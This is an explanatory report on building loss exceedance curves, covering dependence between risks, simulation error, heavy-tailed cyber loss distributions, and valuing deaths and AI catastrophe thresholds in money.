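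Percentiles add up when losses always rise and fall together, so that every risk has its worst year at the same time. *VaR-Efficient Portfolios for a Class of Super- and Sub-Exponentially Decaying Assets Return* notes that this sum is not an upper limit, since some weaker forms of dependence give a larger combined percentile. The safe procedure is to keep every simulated year, add the departments' losses within each year, and then sort the totals. Only expected annual losses can be added directly, and Verisk points out that averages of each year's largest event cannot.

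### Shared causes

All of these figures assume that the risks are independent. Adding losses year by year still assumes this if each department has drawn its random numbers separately. But one stolen password or one flood can cause several losses at once. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) recounts that the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood in the same place, so the flood that followed the tsunami defeated all the redundancy the engineers had planned.

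Suppose a company has ten data centres, each with a 1% chance per year of an outage that costs $50 million. The expected annual loss is $5 million. If the outages are independent, the chance of five or more in a year, which would cost at least $250 million, is about one in 40 million. Now suppose half of each centre's 1% comes from a shared software fault that takes down all ten. Each centre's estimate is unchanged, so reviewing the estimates one at a time would not reveal the difference. The expected annual loss is still $5 million, and the chance of any loss falls from 9.6% to 5.4%. But the company now has at least a one in 200 chance of losing $500 million.

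To include a shared cause, an analyst can simulate it as an event in its own right. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) describes this as a common shock model. The number of events for risk i is the sum of two independent Poisson counts, one for the shared cause and one for everything else. If the shared cause has rate λ₀ and the two risks have total rates λᵢ and λⱼ, the correlation between their counts is

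λ₀ / √(λᵢλⱼ).

For rare events, this correlation can be small even when the events are closely linked. If A has a rate of 0.1 and C a rate of 0.02, and every C event comes from a cause that also triggers A, the correlation is still only 0.45. Experts will probably find it easier to say what could set off both events, and how often, than to guess a correlation. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) reports a similar approach in cyber insurance, where models widely use common risk factors, such as a single vulnerability to which every insured firm is exposed.

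How much a shared cause raises the chance of very large losses depends on the mix of risks. If C happens only in years when A happens, and their yearly probabilities stay the same, the three-risk firm's chance of losing more than $100 million rises only from 1.5% to 1.6%. The chance of losing more than $500 million rises from 0.13% to 0.14%, or to 0.16% if the worst A losses also coincide with the worst C losses. These increases are small because C alone accounts for most of the very large losses. Dependence matters most when a firm has many similar risks whose losses would otherwise average out.

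*Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) considers 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default, whose defaults have correlations below 0.1. In the worst case consistent with those facts, the once-in-1,000-years loss is 50 times what someone who had not yet seen such a year would calculate. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, but it shows that a low measured correlation is poor evidence of a thin tail.

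AI products can share a cause in the same way when they run on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that many developers build on. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a shared fault has a 3% chance of causing one unit of harm, and separate faults cause 0.15 units on average. As the number of systems grows, the separate faults average out, but the average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes stays at 0.75 units or more, about four times the expected harm of 0.18. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) mentions a real shared flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and exposed customer data to theft.

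Firms rarely have the data to measure dependence. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its risk assessors, *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), recommends running the model under a range of assumed dependencies and reporting how much the results change, especially when the high end of the distribution matters.

### How many trials are enough

A simulation estimates a probability by counting, and counts of rare events are unreliable. If the true probability is p and the analyst runs n trials, the typical error as a share of p is

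√((1 − p) / (np)),

a result that Laub, in *Rare-event simulation*, derives from the binomial distribution. For small p it is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected count. Applied to a loss with a 0.1% chance per year, the formula gives these errors:

| Trials | Expected number of such years | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% |
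| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3% |

With 1,000 trials, there is a 37% chance that the simulation contains no such year, and the curve would then reach zero too early. Zscaler's *Quantifying Loss With Monte Carlo Simulation* describes a commercial security product that runs 1,000 trials. That is enough for the upper part of a curve, where a 25% probability has a typical relative error of about 5%, but it would be too few for the three-risk firm's tail, or even for its average. The firm's yearly losses have a standard deviation of about $43 million, so the expected annual loss estimated from 1,000 trials would typically be off by $1.4 million, or about a fifth.

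When someone reads the curve from a probability to a loss, the error in the probability becomes an error in dollars. The three-risk firm has a 0.1% chance of losing more than about $560 million. In a simulation of 10,000 trials, the estimate of that amount is the tenth-largest total, and 95% of simulations of this size would put it between about $430 million and $770 million. With 100,000 trials, the range narrows to about $510 million to $610 million. Shevchenko advises at least 100,000 trials for a loss this rare.

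The EPA tells its assessors to run more simulations than they think necessary, and to repeat the exercise with different random numbers to check whether the tail is stable. It also recommends recording the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so others can reproduce the result. When trials are slow, analysts can use importance sampling, which makes the rare event happen more often in the simulation and gives each occurrence proportionately less weight. A firm with three risks can run a million trials instead.

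Extra trials reduce only the sampling error. If C's true probability is 4% but the model uses 2%, a million trials will produce a precise but inaccurate loss curve.

### Separating bad luck from ignorance

The three-risk firm doesn't know whether C will happen next year, which is outcome variability. It also may not know that C's probability is 2%, which is parameter uncertainty. More data can reduce parameter uncertainty, but *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that variability remains even when analysts know its distribution better. The basic algorithm treats every parameter as known. Shevchenko makes the same assumption but cautions that parameter uncertainty can have a significant effect when losses are rare and large, because there is little history from which to estimate the parameters.

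Two-level simulation separates chance from ignorance by running one loop inside another. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes the procedure for risk analysis in general. The computer first draws a set of parameters from distributions that express the experts' uncertainty about them. It holds those parameters fixed while it simulates many outcomes, then draws a new set and repeats. When the outcomes are losses, each pass through the outer loop produces a complete exceedance curve. The slope of each curve reflects chance, while the spread between the curves reflects the experts' uncertainty about the parameters.

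Suppose two equally credible experts put C's probability at 0.5% and 3.5%. The average is 2%, so a one-level simulation produces the same curve as before, with a 0.13% chance of losing more than $500 million. A two-level simulation produces a curve for each expert, with chances of 0.05% and 0.20%. The average is still the right probability for a bet on next year. But unlike the single curve, the two curves show that finding out which expert is right could be worth money if the firm would buy a safeguard at 0.20% but not at 0.05%.

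The distinction also matters over longer periods, because an error in a parameter persists every year, while chance outcomes are independent from one year to the next. If C's probability is known to be 2%, the chance that it happens at least twice in a decade is 1.6%. If it is either 0.5% or 3.5%, the chance is 2.3%. Errors can also be shared across risks within one year. An expert who is too optimistic about the firm's defences will probably underestimate A, B and C together, so the shared error acts like a shared cause. The outer loop has to draw the three probabilities jointly to capture this effect.

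Two-level simulation requires more from the experts, who have to give one range for the cost of a single event and another for the average cost, because no program can separate the two afterwards. EPA therefore wants assessors to state whether each input distribution represents variability, uncertainty or both.

It also needs many more trials. Oracle's *Generating 2D Simulation Results*, a guide to the spreadsheet add-in Crystal Ball, uses 100 outer trials with 1,000 inner trials each, so each curve is drawn from only 1,000 of the 100,000 simulated outcomes. At a probability of 0.1%, the curves would spread apart through sampling error alone, even if all 100 sets of parameters were identical, and a reader could easily mistake that spread for disagreement about the risk.

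## How the choice of distribution sets the size of the tail

A two-level simulation varies the parameters of each distribution but keeps its shape, which the experts never chose. An expert's 90% interval fixes only two points of the distribution and does not determine how large the worst 5% of losses could be. That depends on the distribution the analyst picks, which is often the software's default. This choice can affect the estimates for very large losses more than anything the expert said.

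### Three distributions for one interval

Risk A in the three-risk firm has a 90% interval of $1 million to $100 million. Under the lognormal distribution used so far, losses have no upper limit, but their probability falls faster and faster as they grow. A loss above $1 billion is 100 times less likely than one above $100 million.

PERT, which comes from project planning, has a firm minimum and maximum. The analyst also supplies a most likely value, and the mean is

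(minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6.

If the analyst enters $1 million, $10 million and $100 million as the PERT's minimum, most likely value and maximum, the mean is $23.5 million and no loss can exceed $100 million, although the expert thought one in 20 would. Raising the maximum helps, but a standard PERT without negative losses cannot reproduce the expert's interval, because its 95th percentile is never more than about 44 times its 5th. Vose Software's *Probability distributions used in Tamara* presents the finite maximum of a modified PERT as an advantage, because the program will never generate an impossibly long project delay. A finite maximum is reasonable when something limits the outcome.

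The Pareto distribution, or power law, has the form

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly the probability falls. To fit it to A's interval, the analyst needs a 95% chance of exceeding $1 million and a 5% chance of exceeding $100 million. The probability must therefore fall by a factor of 19 while the loss grows by a factor of 100, so α = ln 19 / ln 100, or about 0.64, and m is about $0.92 million. From then on, every tenfold increase in the loss divides its probability by 4.4, however large the loss already is.

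| Distribution for one loss from A ($ million) | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT (1, 10, 100) | 20 | 54 | 68 | 81 | 23.5 |
| Lognormal | 10 | 100 | 260 | 756 | 26.6 |
| Pareto | 2.7 | 100 | 1,200 | 45,000 | infinite |

The lognormal and the Pareto both match the expert's interval exactly, but their 99.9th percentiles differ by a factor of 60. Calling a tail "heavy" does not settle which one to use, because both distributions meet a common definition of the term. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) sets out this definition, under which a heavy tail falls more slowly than an exponential.

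### The effect on the firm's curve

Suppose the analyst changes only the distribution of A's losses, leaving A's yearly probability at 10% and B and C unchanged. The chance that at least one event exceeds a given amount is then as follows.

| Amount | A is PERT | A is lognormal | A is Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| $100 million | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| $500 million | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
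| $1 billion | 0.019% | 0.024% | 0.13% |
| $10 billion | almost 0 | 1 in 15 million | 0.026% |

Switching from the lognormal to the Pareto makes a moderately bad year less likely and a ruinous one more likely. The chance of losing more than $500 million roughly doubles, and A replaces C as the main source of such losses. A firm that had planned to spend its security budget on C might now spend it on A.

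Running more trials reduces only the sampling error within each model, so it cannot show which column is right. In the Pareto model, more trials do not stabilize the average either, because the mean, which equals the area under the exceedance curve, is infinite when α is 1 or less. A run of 100,000 years contains about 10,000 losses from A, and there is an even chance that the largest exceeds $3 trillion, which would add $30 million to the run's average annual loss. In a run of a million years, there is an even chance that the largest exceeds about $108 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, which would add $108 million. An average that rises with every longer run suggests an infinite mean rather than a programming error.

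No firm can lose $3 trillion, so it is sensible to cap the loss, but the cap then largely determines the mean. The mean loss from A is $30 million with a cap of $1 billion, which is close to the lognormal's, and $71 million with a cap of $10 billion. The probability of exceeding $500 million is the same under both caps, which is a good reason to judge such a risk by its exceedance curve rather than its mean loss.

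### Why uncertain parameters thicken the tail

Uncertainty about a distribution's parameters also raises the estimated probability of large losses. Suppose A's losses are lognormal, but the analyst is unsure of σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, and thinks 1.1 and 1.7 equally likely, which average to the 1.4 used above. The probability of a loss over $500 million is 0.02% if σ is 1.1 and 1.07% if it is 1.7, so the overall probability is about 0.54%. This is more than the 0.26% for a σ known to be 1.4, because the higher value raises the probability far more than the lower value reduces it.

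The effect is strongest when an analyst estimates the parameters from a short loss history. Suppose a firm has recorded ten losses whose logarithms have the same mean and standard deviation as A's. A lognormal with those two parameters has a 99.9th percentile of $756 million. The analyst could instead start with no strong view about μ or σ and average over all the values that could have produced the ten losses. The logarithm of the next loss then follows a Student's t distribution, and the 99.9th percentile rises to $5.5 billion. With 100 recorded losses, it would be $870 million. The averaged distribution also has an infinite mean, although every lognormal in the average has a finite one.

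This correction does not automatically apply to an expert's interval. An expert who gives an honest range for a single event has already included their uncertainty about the typical size of such events, so widening the distribution would count that uncertainty twice.

### What fits to cyber losses have found

Many studies of cyber losses find tails closer to the Pareto than to the lognormal, though they have fewer usable losses than the size of the databases suggests. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) started with 132,126 events collected by the data company Advisen, but only 3,792 had both a known financial loss and the victim details the study needed. Among malicious data breaches, the mean loss was $24.9 million and the median $0.53 million. Most of their estimated tail exponents were below 0.5, which would imply an infinite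 mean.

In *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023), Eling, Ibragimov and Ning fitted the tails of two databases, one of them Advisen's, and separated malicious from negligent events. Their preferred estimates of the tail exponent for financial losses ran from 0.64 to 1.15. For malicious events in the Advisen data, the exponent was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 1.17. The interval is wide because only 87 losses were large enough to use. Three of the four confidence intervals include 1, the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean.

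Other researchers take firm but opposing positions on whether the expected loss is finite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, a range that includes the 0.64 fitted to risk A, but concedes that no real dataset can prove an infinite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds that the expected loss is finite, and the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) reports that losses in Advisen's data "neatly fit a lognormal distribution". Cyentia, a security research firm, was describing the whole range of losses, most of them small, and a lognormal can fit those well but still fit the few largest poorly.

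Cyentia's own figures for extreme events suggest as much. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examined 103 of the largest losses from 2015 to 2019. Just over a quarter exceeded $100 million, and five reached $1 billion. The count fell by a factor of about five for a tenfold increase in size, implying an exponent of about 0.7. With a lognormal like A's, it would have fallen by a factor of 100. Five events are too few for a precise estimate, and a lognormal with a much larger σ would fit better than A's.

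Attacks that hit many organisations at once may follow a similar pattern. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Because the claims did not reveal full economic losses, the researchers measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The power law they fitted had a tail exponent of 0.74. A lognormal fitted slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers chose the power law because they wanted a worst case.

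Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated to an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, which was the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. The average estimate was one such event every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years across repeated resamplings of the data. This spread is so wide that the average is of little use. They also give a reason why the true tail may be thinner. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard about it switched off their computers before the malware reached them, and a power law fitted to smaller events would not account for such reactions.

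All of these databases have gaps. *Modelling maximum cyber incident losses* criticizes the published fits for relying on public sources, which may not be complete or representative. Companies have reason to keep quiet about losses, and journalists are more likely to report big ones. Insurance claims avoid part of this problem because policyholders have to report a loss to be paid.

### What 69,683 insurance claims show

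Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed 69,683 American cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Insurers had paid or set aside money for 38,181 of the claims, and the published distribution of losses covers 24,873.

| Victim's annual revenue | Median loss | Top 2.5% exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million | $38,000 | about $1 million |
| Over $250 million | $283,000 | $22 million |
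| All claims | $83,000 | $5 million |

These medians are far below those from public reports. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) puts the median loss at almost $3 million, up from $190,000 about 15 years earlier. A firm's choice of source for its typical loss could change its curve as much as its choice of distribution.

Verizon also reports that a tenth of all claims exceeded $920,000, and this third point allows a rough test of the distribution's shape. With a lognormal through the median and the $920,000 point, the top 2.5% would begin at $3.3 million, and with a Pareto through the same points, at $7.3 million. The actual figure is just over $5 million. The average also suggests a heavy tail. Verizon declined to publish it but revealed that it has seven figures, so it is larger than about nine claims in ten. A lognormal through the median and the $5 million point would have a mean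 of only about $740,000. Some of this heaviness must come from combining small firms with large ones, and a single firm's losses could be less spread out.

For large firms alone, the two published figures are not enough to show whether losses follow a lognormal or a Pareto distribution. A lognormal fitted to them puts the 99.9th percentile at about $270 million, and a Pareto puts it at about $2.4 billion.

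Claims data are least reliable in the tail. They record only what a policy covers, so they omit damage to reputation and other uninsured costs, and any loss above the policy limit is recorded as the limit. Only about 0.7% of claims reached the limit, which hardly affects the median but could remove much of the tail. Among failures of widely used software, the top 2.5% of recorded losses exceeded $100 million, and Verizon warns that these figures reflect policy limits. Large companies often stack several policies, and the dataset may not include the top one. Some claims were still open, including 60% of those from 2025, and lawsuits can add to a loss for years. Verizon therefore describes its figures as floors.

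*Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports a comparison by Cyberwrite, a company that sells cyber risk models. All ten of its large-company cases cost more than the $22 million mark. The worst, the 2024 attack on the American payment processor Change Healthcare, cost about $3.1 billion. About one in 70,000 large-firm claims would be that big if they followed the lognormal above, compared with one in 1,200 if they followed the Pareto. Cyberwrite chose the cases because they were severe, so they can't be used to estimate how often such losses happen. They do show that a model is wrong if it treats a $3 billion loss as practically impossible for any large company.

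Five of the ten losses also exceeded the one-in-100 loss in Cyberwrite's own model. Since there are thousands of large companies, some will have losses above that level every year even if the model is perfect. The size of the excess is harder to explain, because the model's figure for Change Healthcare was $231 million, less than a tenth of the actual loss. Cyberwrite replies that its model describes a typical company of that size and sector.

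### Fitting the tail separately

Extreme value methods fit the largest losses without assuming that they follow the same pattern as small ones. In the most common version, called peaks over threshold, the analyst chooses a high threshold u, sets aside every loss below it, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the others exceed it:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

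In the generalized Pareto distribution, β sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail eventually behaves like a Pareto with α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. Mathematicians have proved that the generalized Pareto approximates the tails of a very wide range of distributions above a high enough threshold. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, used this method to separate everyday cyber risks from extreme ones.

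The exponent α is hard to estimate because large losses are rare. With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of the usual estimate is about α/√k. An analyst would need roughly 300 such losses to tell an exponent of 0.9 from 1 with 95% confidence, and few firms have suffered even ten. Lowering the threshold supplies more losses but brings in ordinary ones that may follow a different pattern. The choice of threshold can also put the estimate above or below 1. When Eling and colleagues measured malicious events by the number of accounts affected, one method of choosing the threshold gave an exponent of 0.84 and another gave 1.29.

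Insurers face the same shortage of data. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) write in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* that insurers combine their own records with losses from related risks and with expert opinion, and sometimes have to price a risk with no data at all. To model the whole range of losses, insurers often splice two distributions, one for ordinary claims and a heavy-tailed one for large claims. In an example with 1,500 liability claims, Albrecher and Beirlant start the heavy tail at the 50th-largest claim.

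Splicing would also suit risk A. The analyst could keep the lognormal up to $100 million, which preserves the $10 million median, and use a Pareto tail for the largest 5% of losses. The firm's chance of losing more than $500 million would then be 0.14% with a tail exponent of 1.5, 0.20% with an exponent of 1, and 0.28% with an exponent of 0.64.

Data will rarely determine the exponent, so the analyst should ask the expert about it with a question that someone who knows the business can think about, such as "If a loss from A passes $100 million, what is the chance that it also passes $500 million?" The lognormal implies 5% and the Pareto 36%. To answer well, the expert would consider what might stop the loss from growing, such as a limit on transfers or a backup that attackers cannot reach. The expert should also give a median, because without one the chance of losing more than $10 million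 ranges from 4.4% to 9.9% in the table above.

Physical and legal limits can justify cutting a tail off, or making it fall faster beyond some point. Albrecher and Beirlant find signs that German flood losses from 1980 to 2013 have an upper limit, which they estimate at 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. However, 34 years of floods provide only limited evidence about the next century. A company's owners can usually lose no more than the company is worth, but losses to others aren't limited to that amount. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, as Hinton recounts.

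It is worth running the simulation with at least one lighter and one heavier tail than the one the analyst prefers, and plotting all the curves. Each curve can be solid as far as the evidence goes and dashed beyond it. For risk A, the solid part should end at $100 million, the upper end of the expert's interval. If the firm would buy the same safeguards at a 0.13% chance of losing $500 million as at 0.28%, it doesn't need to settle which distribution is right. If it would not, decision-makers need to know that the difference between those probabilities comes from the analyst's choice of distribution.

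## Putting deaths and irreversible harm on a money axis

A loss curve has one horizontal axis, so every loss on it needs the same unit. Fraud and lost output are already measured in money. Analysts usually convert deaths to money using the value of a statistical life, which is the total that a group of people would pay for small safety improvements that together prevent one expected death.

### How small risks become a price per life

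The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains how to calculate the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

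The department relies on wage studies, in which economists compare pay in dangerous and safer jobs, adjust for other differences, and divide the extra pay by the extra risk. In 2013 it found 15 studies that used a full count of American deaths at work. The nine it kept averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It dropped two of the other six because their estimates, $22 million and $36 million, looked implausibly high. The method assumes that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, and the department concedes that they may not.

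Inflation and rising incomes have since pushed the figure up. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. The same value applies to everyone, whatever their age or income.

An accident that kills 1,000 people therefore counts as

1,000 × $14.2 million = $14.2 billion.

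If an event causes deaths valued at $14.2 billion and destroys $3 billion of property, it belongs at $17.2 billion on the horizontal axis. With a yearly probability of 0.1%, the deaths alone add $14.2 million to the expected annual loss.

If a curve counts only deaths, converting them to money relabels the axis without changing any probabilities. The price per life matters when an analyst adds deaths to other losses or compares them with the cost of a safeguard.

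### From small risks to mass death

The department assumes that people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk, but warns that this fails once the payment becomes a large part of someone's yearly income. The conversion therefore becomes less reliable as the risk to each person grows, whatever the total number of deaths. If the 1,000-death accident could strike anyone among 340 million Americans, avoiding it is worth about 4 cents a year to each of them. If it would instead kill half the people in a town of 2,000, each resident faces a yearly risk of one in 2,000, and the same formula gives a payment of $7,100 a year per resident, which many could not afford.

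Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, apply the value of a statistical life to pandemics because even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying. They caution that people might pay far more to avoid certain death. Adding up the value over a whole population also doesn't make sense. Estimates typically range from 3 to 10 times a person's average lifetime income or consumption, so the total would be several times what everyone will ever earn. Analysts also can't assess large catastrophes one at a time, because a society that gives up a tenth of its consumption to avert one has less left to spend on the next.

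*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) extends the conversion to human extinction. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of extinction is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones argues that the money buys decades of remaining life, so spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate if the risk arises within 10 to 20 years. This addresses whether people could afford the spending, but the calculation still applies a value based on risks of about one in 10,000 to a risk 100 times larger.

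Direct evidence on how people value larger or smaller risks is thin and contradictory. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) describes one expert who was asked about risks of death between one in 1,000 and one in 20, and whose stated payments to avoid them were proportional to the risk within a factor of two. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) recounts an experiment in which researchers told people that one of a billion pills was deadly and offered them $220,000 to swallow one. About half refused, which implies that they valued their lives at more than $220 trillion.

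Richard Posner, an American judge, guessed the opposite, that people would demand almost nothing for bearing a minuscule risk. He therefore valued each life at $50,000 when assessing the risk that a particle accelerator destroys the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a small chance of losing a life does not make that life worth less, and instead multiplies a standard $5 million per life by the world's population. This change in valuation alone makes the loss 100 times larger, before any estimate of its probability.

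A fixed price per life also treats 1,000 deaths in one disaster as no worse than 1,000 separate deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that a risk-averse society should treat N deaths together as at least N times as costly as one death. If so, $14.2 billion is the lowest reasonable figure for the 1,000-death accident.

### Weitzman's argument about catastrophe

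The economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Cost-benefit analysis usually assumes that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, and in a common version of this assumption, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Suppose the utility of consuming C is −1/C, where normal consumption is 1. There is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of normal, a 0.2% chance that it falls to a hundredth and a 0.04% chance that it falls to a thousandth. The pattern continues indefinitely, with each further tenfold fall a fifth as likely as the one before. The first three disasters reduce expected utility by 0.09, 0.20 and 0.40. Each later one reduces it by about twice as much as the one before, so the total expected loss is infinite.

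Weitzman showed that such a tail can arise when analysts don't know how widely future growth might vary. Averaging over the possibilities gives falls in consumption the same kind of heavy tail that risk A had when its parameters came from ten recorded losses. A planner who took the result literally would give up almost all present consumption to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the expected loss finite, but the result depends largely on the minimum chosen, just as it did on the cap on risk A's losses. In the example, the expected loss is 0.34 with a minimum of one hundredth of normal consumption and 0.79 with a minimum of one thousandth. Weitzman likened the missing number to a value of statistical life for civilisation as a whole, which cannot be estimated from studies of wages.

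William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result requires both a very heavy tail and a utility that falls without limit. Martin and Pindyck mention Arrow and Priebsch's utility function, which has a limit, but choosing such a function again requires a judgement about the worst outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same sensitivity for AI. When its risk-aversion parameter is 1, a planner would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At higher values, the planner would either not build the AI or give up almost everything.

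A loss curve avoids the infinite average because the probability of exceeding any amount is at most 1. The analyst still has to place extinction somewhere on the money axis, and Weitzman's argument is a good reason to distrust the amount chosen.

Economists often defend a harmful project by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. This argument also fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The value of a statistical life partly avoids this problem because it measures what people would pay beforehand to reduce a risk, but it leaves out people not yet born. Jones gives them no weight in his main calculation and still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of his scenarios.

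### The firm's loss and society's loss

So far the conversion has counted everyone's losses, but most companies draw curves of their own. Limited liability caps what the owners can lose. If L is the total harm for which the firm is responsible and W is what the firm is worth, the owners lose whichever is smaller, and their curve is

P(min(L, W) > x) = P(L > x) if x < W, and 0 if x ≥ W.

Suppose a firm worth $2 billion has a 0.1% chance per year of causing the 1,000-death accident. Even if courts awarded the full $14.2 billion, the owners could lose only $2 billion, and victims, creditors, insurers or taxpayers would bear the rest. The expected annual loss is $14.2 million for society and $2 million for the owners. A safeguard that halves the probability is worth $7.1 million a year to society but only $1 million to the owners, so they have no financial reason to buy it if it costs $5 million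 a year.

Adding the firm's loss to everyone else's can overstate society's loss. Damages move money from the firm's owners to the victims, so counting both the payment and the deaths would count the same harm twice. Customers who leave for a competitor cost the firm money, but society may lose very little. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to draw the firm's curve or society's before listing the losses.

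The law can cut off the firm's curve well before W. A bill in the Illinois Senate, SB 3444, would free developers of the most advanced AI models from liability if their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, among other conditions. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Under such a law, a developer could owe damages for 99 deaths and nothing for 1,000, so its own curve would show very little about the largest disasters.

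Governments similarly overlook deaths among people who are not their citizens. Chevalier's *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones, points out that Jones does not say who would do the spending, and considers national governments that each act only for their own citizens. An American government acting this way would count about 4% of the deaths in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

### Exchange rates implied by AI thresholds

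Definitions of an AI catastrophe often pair a number of deaths with an amount of money. In August, xAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot Grok, said it would focus on requests that posed a real risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a threshold of more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Dividing the money by the deaths gives $10 million per death for xAI and $100,000 per death for the survey.

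The experts gave their ratings in late 2025, and the survey report appeared in June 2026. xAI has changed its wording twice since August 2025. In December, xAI (2025) adopted the definition in California's law on frontier AI, which sets the limits at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The current framework, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and specifies no number of deaths or amount of money.

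New York made a similar change to its RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original thresholds as 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that legislators then adopted California's figures, which take effect in January 2027. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), sets a much higher threshold.

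| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | over 1 million deaths | over $100 billion | $100,000 |
| xAI, August 2025 | over 100 deaths | over $1 billion | $10 million |
| New York, as first signed | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California, and New York as amended | over 50 deaths or serious injuries | over $1 billion | $20 million |
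| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly $100 million |

Nobody offered these figures as exchange rates. New York's amendment doubled the implied price per casualty, but it also brought the state's law into line with California's, and it is hard to read it as a decision that lives were worth twice as much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent across types of harm. Their next level down, "severe", goes up to 1 million deaths but only $10 billion, which implies $10,000 per death.

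The mismatch matters when someone puts such a threshold on a money axis. At the Transportation Department's value, 1 million deaths equal $14.2 trillion, 142 times the survey's financial limit, and $100 billion equals about 7,000 deaths. An expert's probability of "catastrophe" could refer to either the 1 million deaths or the $100 billion loss, so an analyst who entered it as the chance of losing $100 billion might greatly understate the harm.

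Joining the limits with "or" can also rank a smaller loss above a larger one, as heat maps can. An attack that killed 90 people and did $900 million of damage would cross neither of xAI's original limits, although the combined loss is about $2.2 billion. An attack that killed 101 people and damaged nothing would cross one of them, with a loss of $1.4 billion.

### Keeping deaths off the money axis

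The simplest alternative is to plot money and deaths separately, using the same simulated years. But two curves don't show whether the worst years for money are also the worst for deaths. A 1% chance of losing over $1 billion and a 1% chance of over 100 deaths could come from the same disasters or different ones. Analysts should therefore keep both totals for every simulated year.

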